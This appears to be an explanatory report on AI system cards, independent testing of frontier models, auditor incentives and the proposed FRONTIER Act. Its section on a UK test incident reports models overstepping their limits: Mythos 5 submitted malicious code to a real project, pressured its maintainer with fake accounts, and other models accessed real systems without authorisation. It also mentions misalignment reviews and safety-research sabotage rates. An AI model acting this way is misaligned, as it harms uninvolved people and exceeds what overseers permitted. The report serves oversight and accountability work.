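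A system card can include a bad result and still give readers the wrong impression. The Norwegian research centre Simula compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, several of the strongest scores depended on Anthropic's internal software or on settings that customers can't use, so outsiders couldn't reproduce them.

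The card also reported that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Simula's researchers objected that this and other declines appeared beneath a reassuring headline. They also criticised a safeguard that made the model worse at some advanced tasks without the user being told. They found similar problems in OpenAI's and Google's cards, but judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compared with rivals' and about test material in its training data. They studied only the documents, so they can't say whether the models were less safe than Anthropic thought.

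### Developers' objections

#### Trade secrets

Detailed documentation can reveal how a company trains its models and where it gets its data. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to keep quiet about training data. This is a good objection to publishing training methods and data sources, but the specimen contains neither. The overlap between training data and test questions is the hardest case, because nobody can measure it without the data. The developer could measure the overlap itself and publish only the percentage, or let an auditor confirm it.

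IBM answered every question about data, computing power and other inputs, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM may lose less by disclosing than a company whose lead depends on a training method its rivals haven't discovered.

#### Security

A general description of how a developer protects its model from theft can also be enough, and a detailed one might help someone steal the model. Eight of the 13 companies described how they prevent model theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions. Wan and colleagues think that giving the level of detail they asked for does little or no harm to security. A hospital can judge whether a developer takes theft seriously without seeing a plan of the developer's network.

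#### Help to attackers

Publishing a list of disguised requests that got past a filter would show people how to misuse the model. Publishing the failure rate is much less dangerous. If 12 of 4,000 disguised requests succeeded, an attacker learns that about one in 333 works, but still has to find one. Attackers also learn from the rate that it is worth persisting, though they could find this out by trying.

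Tests about weapons are more sensitive because even a sample question might reveal something, but Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI has published one with the dangerous parts removed. They scored system cards for three leading models from 2025 against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for reporting tests on chemical and biological weapons. They accepted an outside party's confirmation in place of any sensitive detail a developer withheld. All three cards failed to meet the same seven criteria, some of which had little to do with secrecy. For example, no card specified concretely what result would have disproved its conclusion about the model's abilities.

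#### Selective quotation

Developers also worry that critics, rivals and lawyers will quote only the worst number. The headline "AI missed 12 emergencies" would be accurate about the specimen but would leave out the other 3,988 messages. A developer that tests thoroughly will find more failures than one that hardly tests, and may look worse for it. Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits helps explain why companies publish less about risks than about capabilities. Kierans and colleagues, however, expect good records to reduce a careful company's legal exposure.

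A common format would help, because leaving a section blank would then count against the company. Developers are far from having one. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in five leading developers' documents and 100 other model descriptions, with information about usage under 97 of them. A common format would also limit selective reporting by developers. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that even a rigorous test can mislead if a company reports it selectively, and that companies have strong incentives to do so.

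### Graded disclosure

Most of these objections are about who sees the information, so a developer could answer them by giving different readers different amounts:

- The public would get a summary much like the specimen, with a list of what the developer withheld and why.
- Buyers and vendors would get a confidential annex with sample questions, the exact instructions used in the test, and descriptions of individual failures.
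- Auditors would get the model's raw answers, the discarded runs, the filter's rules and the data needed to check for overlap.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for the results of outside audits. The public would see a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would see everything. The paper also proposes that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, as the specimen's results do when the developer changes the model.

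Graded disclosure has drawbacks. A hospital that finds a serious flaw described in its annex may be unable to warn other hospitals. Patients and other outsiders get only the summary, even though they bear much of the risk. Partnership on AI doesn't think private disclosure can create public trust, and its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour such disclosure. Small hospitals might also have nobody who can interpret an annex, or too little bargaining power to get one.

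Redactions are the hardest problem. SB 53 lets developers remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But a reader who sees "removed to protect trade secrets" can't tell whether the missing passage contains a training method or an embarrassing test result.

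A hospital can sometimes calculate the average of redacted results from the figures it can see. Suppose a developer tests ten equally large groups of patients and redacts the results for two. The eight visible groups average 1 missed emergency per thousand messages, and the developer gives an overall average of 2. The redacted groups must then average (10 × 2 − 8 × 1) ÷ 2, or 6 per thousand, which is above the hospital's limit. This works only if the overall average includes the redacted groups, which the hospital cannot confirm.

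An auditor who had read the full text could publicly answer a narrow question, such as whether any redacted passage contradicts the summary. The hospital would then depend on the auditor instead of the developer, so it would need to know what the auditor had been allowed to see.

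## What independent testing would require

Independent testing is done by a body that neither sells nor buys the model and has no stake in the result. The term covers several kinds of work, and a buyer learns much less from some than from others. So a hospital that relies on an outside tester needs to know what the tester did and how much of the evidence it saw.

### Kinds of outside work

In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, described three things that an outside assessor can do:

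- confirm a developer's own test, by checking how the developer ran it and what the results support
- challenge the developer's conclusion with a different method
- supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks

Two kinds of work are not on that list. An auditor can examine how a company behaves, and researchers can test a product without being invited.

An assessor can confirm a test by repeating it. They might run the message assistant on the same 4,000 messages, with the same instructions and marking rules. That could expose a scoring bug or a result that depends on one setting. The assessor needs almost the same version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, which the Forum admits is often hard to get.

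An assessor can also review a test's design without running anything, for example by checking whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking skill or only puzzle-solving. A design review would catch too narrow a definition of "emergency" but miss a bug. Or the assessor can review the whole argument from the results to the release decision, looking for mistakes such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. This kind of review relies on documents that describe how the safeguards should work, which may not match how they actually work.

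None of this helps with a danger that the original test could not detect. In the earlier example, a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, and testers who would find 80% of real dangers found nothing, which left a 4.8% chance. A second clean result lowers that figure only if the second test can find dangers that the original one missed:

| Share of the missed dangers that a second test would find | Chance that the model is dangerous after two clean results |
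|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Half | 2.4% |
| 80% | 1.0% |

An exact repeat of a test belongs in the top row. It guards against sloppy work, but a developer that wants to find its own blind spots has to let someone else use a different method.

Having outside experts supply expertise is the weakest form of proof that a model is safe. The Forum says this work is more about designing specialised tests or adding staff at busy times than evaluating a developer's safety claims. A developer could truthfully announce that outside biologists took part in its testing when they had only helped write the questions. OpenAI divides its outside work into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which experts try the model on tasks from their field. A buyer who reads "tested by outside experts" should ask which of these took place.

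The buyer should also ask what the experts were trying to find out. OpenAI recommends that every report state whether the test examined what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. It also recommends that the report give evidence that the result is valid. A test designed for one of these purposes can mislead about the others, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

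An audit of conduct examines the company itself. A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety rules, such as having senior staff review the weapons tests before a release. A company with lax rules could pass every compliance audit, so an adequacy assessment judges whether the rules and safeguards are good enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, and to cover the whole company rather than single models, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released.

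### What each level of access reveals

A tester with an ordinary account sees what customers see, so it can check whether the product on sale behaves like the version the developer tested. A special test account can't confirm this, because it might have a different version or different filters. But an ordinary account reveals little about what a model could do without its safeguards.

To check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the tester needs a version with the safeguards off. With this access, the tester can also see how much each safeguard contributes. A tester with an ordinary account would have missed the problem that SecureBio found when it tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its filters.

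Some claims are about why a model behaves well, such as a claim that its good behaviour wasn't merely the result of recognising the test. To check that claim, a tester needs the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, measurements of the activity inside the network, or both.

A tester who has a model's weights can retrain a copy to check a claim that nobody could cheaply remove the model's refusals or restore an ability the developer had left out. Some developers let customers retrain a model through an interface, but the developer's filters limit what a tester can try. Anyone can do this work on an open-weight model. For a closed model, the tester would probably have to work on the developer's computers, because a copy of the weights would be worth stealing.

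A tester needs the company's records and a chance to question its staff, because access to the model alone would not reveal that a developer ran a test five times and published the best result. A tester would also need this access to establish METR's finding, reported in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

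In recent months, testers and developers have argued most about giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised this access in September 2026. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

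OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, but on narrower terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what assessors have missed.

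OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised.

A tester can have extensive access of one kind and lack another. For example, a tester who has the model's weights may never see discarded test results, and one who has every document may never have used the model. A buyer therefore needs a more specific description of the tester's access than "full access".

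### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They define the levels by how auditors work and how much they take on trust. The third column translates this for a buyer:

| Level | How the auditors work | What a buyer could believe | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine one system | The system has the stated properties, provided that the company was honest and left nothing important out | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
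| 2 | They see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | The main safety claims fit the company's own records | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | They take still less for granted and cover all the relevant systems, processes and risks | A serious gap in the company's account is unlikely | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | The findings would hold even if the company had tried to mislead the auditors | Not yet feasible |

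A hospital doesn't need the same level for every claim. Level 1 could be enough for the assistant's error rate on ordinary messages, because the hospital's own test would probably expose a false figure. It would only weakly support a claim that the developer protects its weights from theft, because the hospital can't check that.

The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, whether those findings are good or bad. A level 4 audit might show conclusively that a company's safeguards don't work. Buyers would therefore be wrong to treat "level 4" as a safety rating, though developers might encourage them to in their marketing.

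Higher levels need more private information, so Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to protect it. A company could show its most sensitive documents to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that no outsider may read, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

### METR's review of Anthropic

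METR's October 2026 review shows how an outside reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion and still reject much of the case for it. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which has passages the public one lacks, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

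Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Who carries the burden of proof would matter a great deal. On this evidence, Anthropic would fail if it had to prove that its models weren't misaligned, and a regulator would probably fail if it had to prove that they were. Anthropic could still meet a rule that required only low risk, as long as its models remained too weak to do catastrophic harm.

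That support may not last, because the next model could be more capable. Safety would then depend more on safeguards, which Anthropic itself considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had hidden misalignment throughout its behaviour.

The review also shows why a tester's access matters. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public, perhaps with good reason, since details of monitoring could help someone evade it. Those examples led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

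Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check before publication. It is somewhat reassuring that such a critical review was published, but when a company has a veto, readers can't tell whether other reviews went unpublished.

METR had better terms for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also had much more access than before. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

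In May, METR had similarly agreed with the conclusion of a safety report but criticized its evidence. Anthropic's February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report relied on a staff survey with too few participants, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

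This kind of review can also cover several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### When a test reaches outsiders

In July 2026 a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute affected people who had nothing to do with it. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

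Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reports 19 such actions by agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Misbehaviour in nine out of 43 runs is a rate of 21%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. At 21%, a tester with time for only five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong, so a short test can miss even frequent misbehaviour.

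The institute had left the model connected to the internet, as was its standard practice for these tests, and had tested it without the usual cyber safeguards. These choices help testers find out what a model can do, but they also make mistakes more dangerous. The institute no longer allows internet access by default and has tightened its security and monitoring.

Anthropic had similar trouble with tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

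Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. While gathering records for an outside review by METR, it discovered a batch that the search had missed, which contained the fourth case. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test from the UK incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for believing this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models produced similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is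 real.

A developer could otherwise dismiss almost any bad result by saying the model thought it was in a test. In July the model was wrong to think so, and the person maintaining the software was real.

Like the hospital's patients, the software maintainer is an affected outsider, and had not agreed to anything. Anyone who tests dangerous abilities therefore also has to prove that the test can't escape. The institute now holds that test environments must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

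### Researchers without an invitation

Many people who find flaws in AI products have no agreement with the developer. A nurse might notice that a phrase makes a message assistant reveal another patient's record, or a student might find a way past a filter. Their main advantage over invited testers is that nobody has limited what they may look for. But developers' terms often forbid the tests they want to run, and there may be no obvious place to report what they find.

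*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing three protections from software security, where companies commonly invite outsiders to report flaws and sometimes pay them.

One requirement is a legal safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow its published rules. Without it, a careful researcher might not report a flaw, and a criminal could still use it. Longpre and colleagues want developers to offer a safe harbour as part of disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws. A programme limited to stolen passwords, for instance, would not help the nurse.

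The UK incident suggests that a safe harbour needs conditions. A researcher whose AI agent attacks a real software project shouldn't escape responsibility by calling the attack a test. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors only if they follow established good practice, and warn against leaving nobody liable for harm.

Researchers would also use a standard flaw report, so that companies could reproduce problems and decide which to fix first. For the nurse's discovery, a useful report might give:

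- the product and the date, with the model version if she knows it
- the phrase she used and what the assistant revealed
- how often it worked, such as 7 times out of 10
- who could be harmed, and whom she has already told

The third protection is a system for sending each report to everyone affected. Ways of tricking one developer's model often work on others, and the same model may be used in many products. Suppose 40 vendors use the flawed model and each sells to 50 hospitals. If the nurse tells only her hospital's vendor, and it fixes the flaw in its software, the other 1,950 hospitals remain exposed. If the report also reaches the developer, one repair to the model might protect all 2,000. Sharing a report widely does make a leak more likely, so it would make sense to tell those who can fix the flaw before telling the others affected.

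If no strangers have reported a flaw in the hospital's assistant, that may only mean that none of them looked.

### Immature science

Some researchers doubt that anyone knows how to test AI well enough for outside approval to mean much. UK AISI wrote in an early post that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), published by NPR in September, reported that questions remained about both the science and the testers' independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with these testers. The Frontier Model Forum says the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

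This is a strong objection to certificates, but developers use the same young science. If outside tests can't show that a model is safe, the developer's own tests probably can't either. The objection is also much weaker when a test finds a problem. SecureBio, for example, found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals without a mature science.

### Scarce experts

According to the Forum, few outside organisations can assess advanced models rigorously and securely. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that good hacking tests are becoming prohibitively expensive to build, because larger tests use ever more computing power.

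Suppose five organisations could each do six thorough reviews a year, or 30 in total. If twelve companies each released four important models a year, reviewing every one would take 48. But parts of a company, such as its security and decision-making, change more slowly than its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic thorough reviews of these parts, with shorter checks after a major release or a serious incident. One thorough review a year for each company would use 12 of the 30, leaving 18 for the releases that cause most concern. The number of testers would still have to grow if more companies caught up with the leaders.

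### Secrets

Developers worry that testers will carry trade secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly promised them editorial independence. The companies and evaluators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

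These precautions have drawbacks. An employee may be less frank about a safety problem when a colleague is listening, and a ban on working for two companies would leave fewer of the already scarce experts available. Allowing a company to redact trade secrets seems less harmful, but one of Reuters' sources points out that information a company considers secret can also be evidence about risk. METR's right to tell readers when its conclusions depend on redacted material is a reasonable compromise, though readers still can't examine the material.

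### Delay

An outside test takes time, and models change quickly. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR published its October review more than three months after the July date that Anthropic's conclusion applied to. By then, Anthropic had assessed a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

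Developers cause some of the delay. Axios reports that testers may have only days before a release and often share a single connection to the model, which limits how many questions they can ask. If that connection allows 1,000 questions an hour and four testers share it equally, each needs five days to run the 30,000 trials that would support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000. With its own connection, a tester could finish in 30 hours.

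Not every test has to finish before a release either. The vendor can switch off the message assistant if a flaw turns up, so some testing can continue during a limited trial. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't take them back, so it has a much stronger reason to finish testing first. Parts of a review can also be relevant to later models. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, for example, still apply unless Anthropic has changed its methods.

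### Who loses if the testers find nothing

Some critics think outside testing can make matters worse. Torchbearer Community, an advocacy group, objects that testers depend on AI companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms, and that no meaningful rules require a company to stop when the results are bad. It adds that METR's chief executive has said METR's work has not so far provided meaningful oversight. Torchbearer also fears that outside tests shift the burden of proof, because people may come to assume a model is safe unless testers show otherwise. The forum writer made the same complaint in 2023.

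That could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer gives a tester three days for work that needs ten, the tester finds no danger, and the developer announces that its model has passed an independent evaluation. The tester has in effect carried the burden of persuasion, and the developer has benefited from giving the tester too little time.

The developer and the tester could agree beforehand that an unfinished test counts as a failed one, and publish that agreement with the results. The developer would then have a reason to hand over the model sooner and provide a faster connection. But a tester would find it hard to insist on this agreement if the developer can choose another tester.

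## Who should appoint, pay and license the testers

A developer that can choose its own tester can avoid a strict one. Even an honest tester knows that a harsh report may lose it the next contract. The rules for appointing and paying testers therefore affect how much a buyer can trust their reports.

### Showing only the best report

Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of three assessors has an independent 20% chance of missing it. If the developer hires one assessor and has to publish the report, the fault stays hidden 20% of the time. If the developer hires all three and publishes only the most favorable report, the fault stays hidden unless all three find it. The chance that they all do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the fault stays hidden about 49% of the time.

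Nobody in this example lied, and the assessors were equally competent. The same three would protect buyers well if the developer had to publish every report, because the fault would then stay hidden only if all three missed it:

| Assessors hired | Fault stays hidden if the developer publishes only the best report | Fault stays hidden if it publishes every report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
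| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

Real assessors often use similar methods, so they tend to miss the same faults. This gives the developer fewer chances to pass by luck, but extra reports also protect buyers less than the last column shows.

Publishing every report doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient assessor. Suppose one assessor misses 10% of serious faults, another 20% and another 30%. An assessor picked at random would miss 20% on average, but a developer that knew their records could hire the worst one every time. The stricter assessors would lose business until they lowered their standards or closed.

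### Five remedies

A government can license testers, so that only competent firms without a stake in the developer may do the work. This keeps out the worst firms, but a developer can still pick the most lenient licensed firm. Licensing could also worsen the shortage of experts if the rules are hard to meet.

A regulator can assign the tester instead. In a framework for governments published in June, Anthropic (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A regulator would have to keep separate lists for separate skills, since a good biosecurity tester may know little about hacking.

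Assigning assessors to developers doesn't help much if the developer still controls the money. Suppose an assessor charges $2 million for a review and expects five more from the same client. A report that loses the client would cost the assessor $10 million. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that pays the assessors. Thirty reviews a year at that price would cost $60 million, and each developer could pay a share based on its revenue, whatever the assessors found. Contributions would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a developer could threaten to leave the fund after a bad report.

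Rotation limits how long a tester can depend on one client. If a developer has to change assessors every three years, the outgoing firm has less to lose by being frank in its last report. But each new firm has to learn how the company works, and METR's second review of Anthropic this autumn benefited from much more access than its first. Rotation is also difficult if only about five organisations can do the work.

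The last remedy is to let injured people sue careless testers. In the example above, the assessor would lose $10 million by reporting a fault. If the fault had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that a court traced back to the assessor, damages would have to exceed $1 billion for the threat to outweigh the lost business. No small testing organisation could pay that, so liability is a weak remedy for the harms that matter most. It might work better for a firm that tests message assistants, where the harms are smaller and more frequent.

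Good experimental evidence supports combining some of these remedies, though it comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. For half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

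The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much pooled funding or random assignment would achieve alone. Repeating the measurements may have mattered a lot, and it is easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions than to retest a claim that a model won't help cause a disaster.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires outside audits of a simpler kind of AI. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote. They must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how the tool treats different groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the auditor reports a ratio of 0.6.

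The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The law also doesn't forbid using a tool with a bad ratio, although other discrimination laws might.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. Most of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence a human decision, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. A missing report therefore doesn't show whether an employer ignored the law or had no duty to publish.

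The city's own checks were also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. When the comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations.

Better auditors would not have fixed this. The law already had rules about auditors' independence, but it let companies decide whether they needed an audit and relied on complaints from job applicants who often couldn't know that a tool had rejected them. A patient whose emergency the message assistant missed might also not know that the tool was involved.

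### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the biggest developers undergo both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. It has three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below:

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
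|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Those that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a compliance audit every year |
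| Very large | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Get an adequacy assessment from a licensed body at least every six months |

The compliance auditor must have proven competence but doesn't need a licence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor may see whatever records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read documents on the premises and can limit its note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

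The adequacy assessment is more demanding. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. Developers could impose only narrow security restrictions on them, and an assessor's report would have to describe any serious limit on its access. OpenAI currently seems to let only some assessors talk to staff, and the reports would at least make that visible.

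Each assessor has to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a very large developer couldn't hire three assessors and show only one report. But it would still choose its assessor, and it could ask several firms for an informal opinion, then hire the one with the most favorable opinion.

The bill explicitly bans fees that depend on the result only for the compliance auditor. For the licensed assessors, it requires the under secretary to write rules on funding and conflicts of interest, so their independence would depend heavily on those rules. If there were five very large developers and an assessor earned equal fees from two of them, losing either client would cost it half its income from this work.

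#### What counts as adequate

The assessor has to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass. The same model would fail by a wide margin under the sample limits that Wasil and colleagues suggested, which allow some disasters a chance of only 1 in 100,000.

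This standard allows a developer to defend a large risk by promising large benefits, even if the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. Each assessor proposes its own methods when it applies for a licence, so two assessors could reach different answers about the same model.

#### When a developer fails

After a bad assessment, the developer has 14 days to say what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The assessor then gives its opinion of this response, and the government receives both. The bill does not require a good assessment before the model can be sold, although the under secretary's rules could require some corrections.

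Only an emergency order can stop a release. If an assessor finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time after a full one. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

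The developer therefore has to produce evidence, but the government has to prove its case if it wants to stop a release. Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance of catastrophe is between 2% and 10%. The assessor might be unable to call the safeguards adequate, but the model could stay on sale unless the secretary found the danger imminent. Under US drug law, by contrast, officials can refuse a drug because the evidence is inconclusive.

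A developer that skips or obstructs an assessment could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. That is about a fifth of daily revenue for a company that only just qualifies as very large, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, but less than 1% for one with revenue of $50 billion a year. Attorneys general could also ask a court to order compliance, which might worry a rich company more. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to ten years in prison.

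#### When an assessor loses its licence

The under secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if:

- its plan was misleading, or it departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakened its work
- it lost its independence from the AI industry
- its methods became obsolete
- it broke the bill's other rules for assessors
- a model it had verified turned out not to have adequate safeguards

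An assessor can escape the last of these by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended a good enough remedy, and that the developer failed to act. This gives assessors a strong reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to list every weakness they can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

The threat works only if someone discovers the mistake. An assessor that approved a model with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The under secretary could make discovery more likely by ordering extra assessments to check earlier findings, which the bill allows at any time. These checks would resemble the repeated measurements in Gujarat.

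The bill relies on licences because it almost rules out lawsuits against assessors. Licensed assessors would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A claimant would have to prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence, the higher standard that the Supreme Court declined to impose on employers in the overtime case. Few organisations might agree to assess the most dangerous models without this protection, but it would also stop victims from holding a merely careless assessor liable.

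#### From draft to bill

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, written by a supporter, traces the bill to the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Obernolte and Trahan released that draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden some state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

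According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the draft would have had CAISI license the assessors and let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous model. Fathom was pleased with the draft because it has spent two years promoting licensed assessors. The bill instead gives the licensing to the new under secretary and the emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce. It also removes the end date from the limit on state laws.

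The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. On September 17, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved had reached the House floor. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

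### Models below the threshold

The bill might not apply to many of the best models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. They included some of the most capable models in the world.

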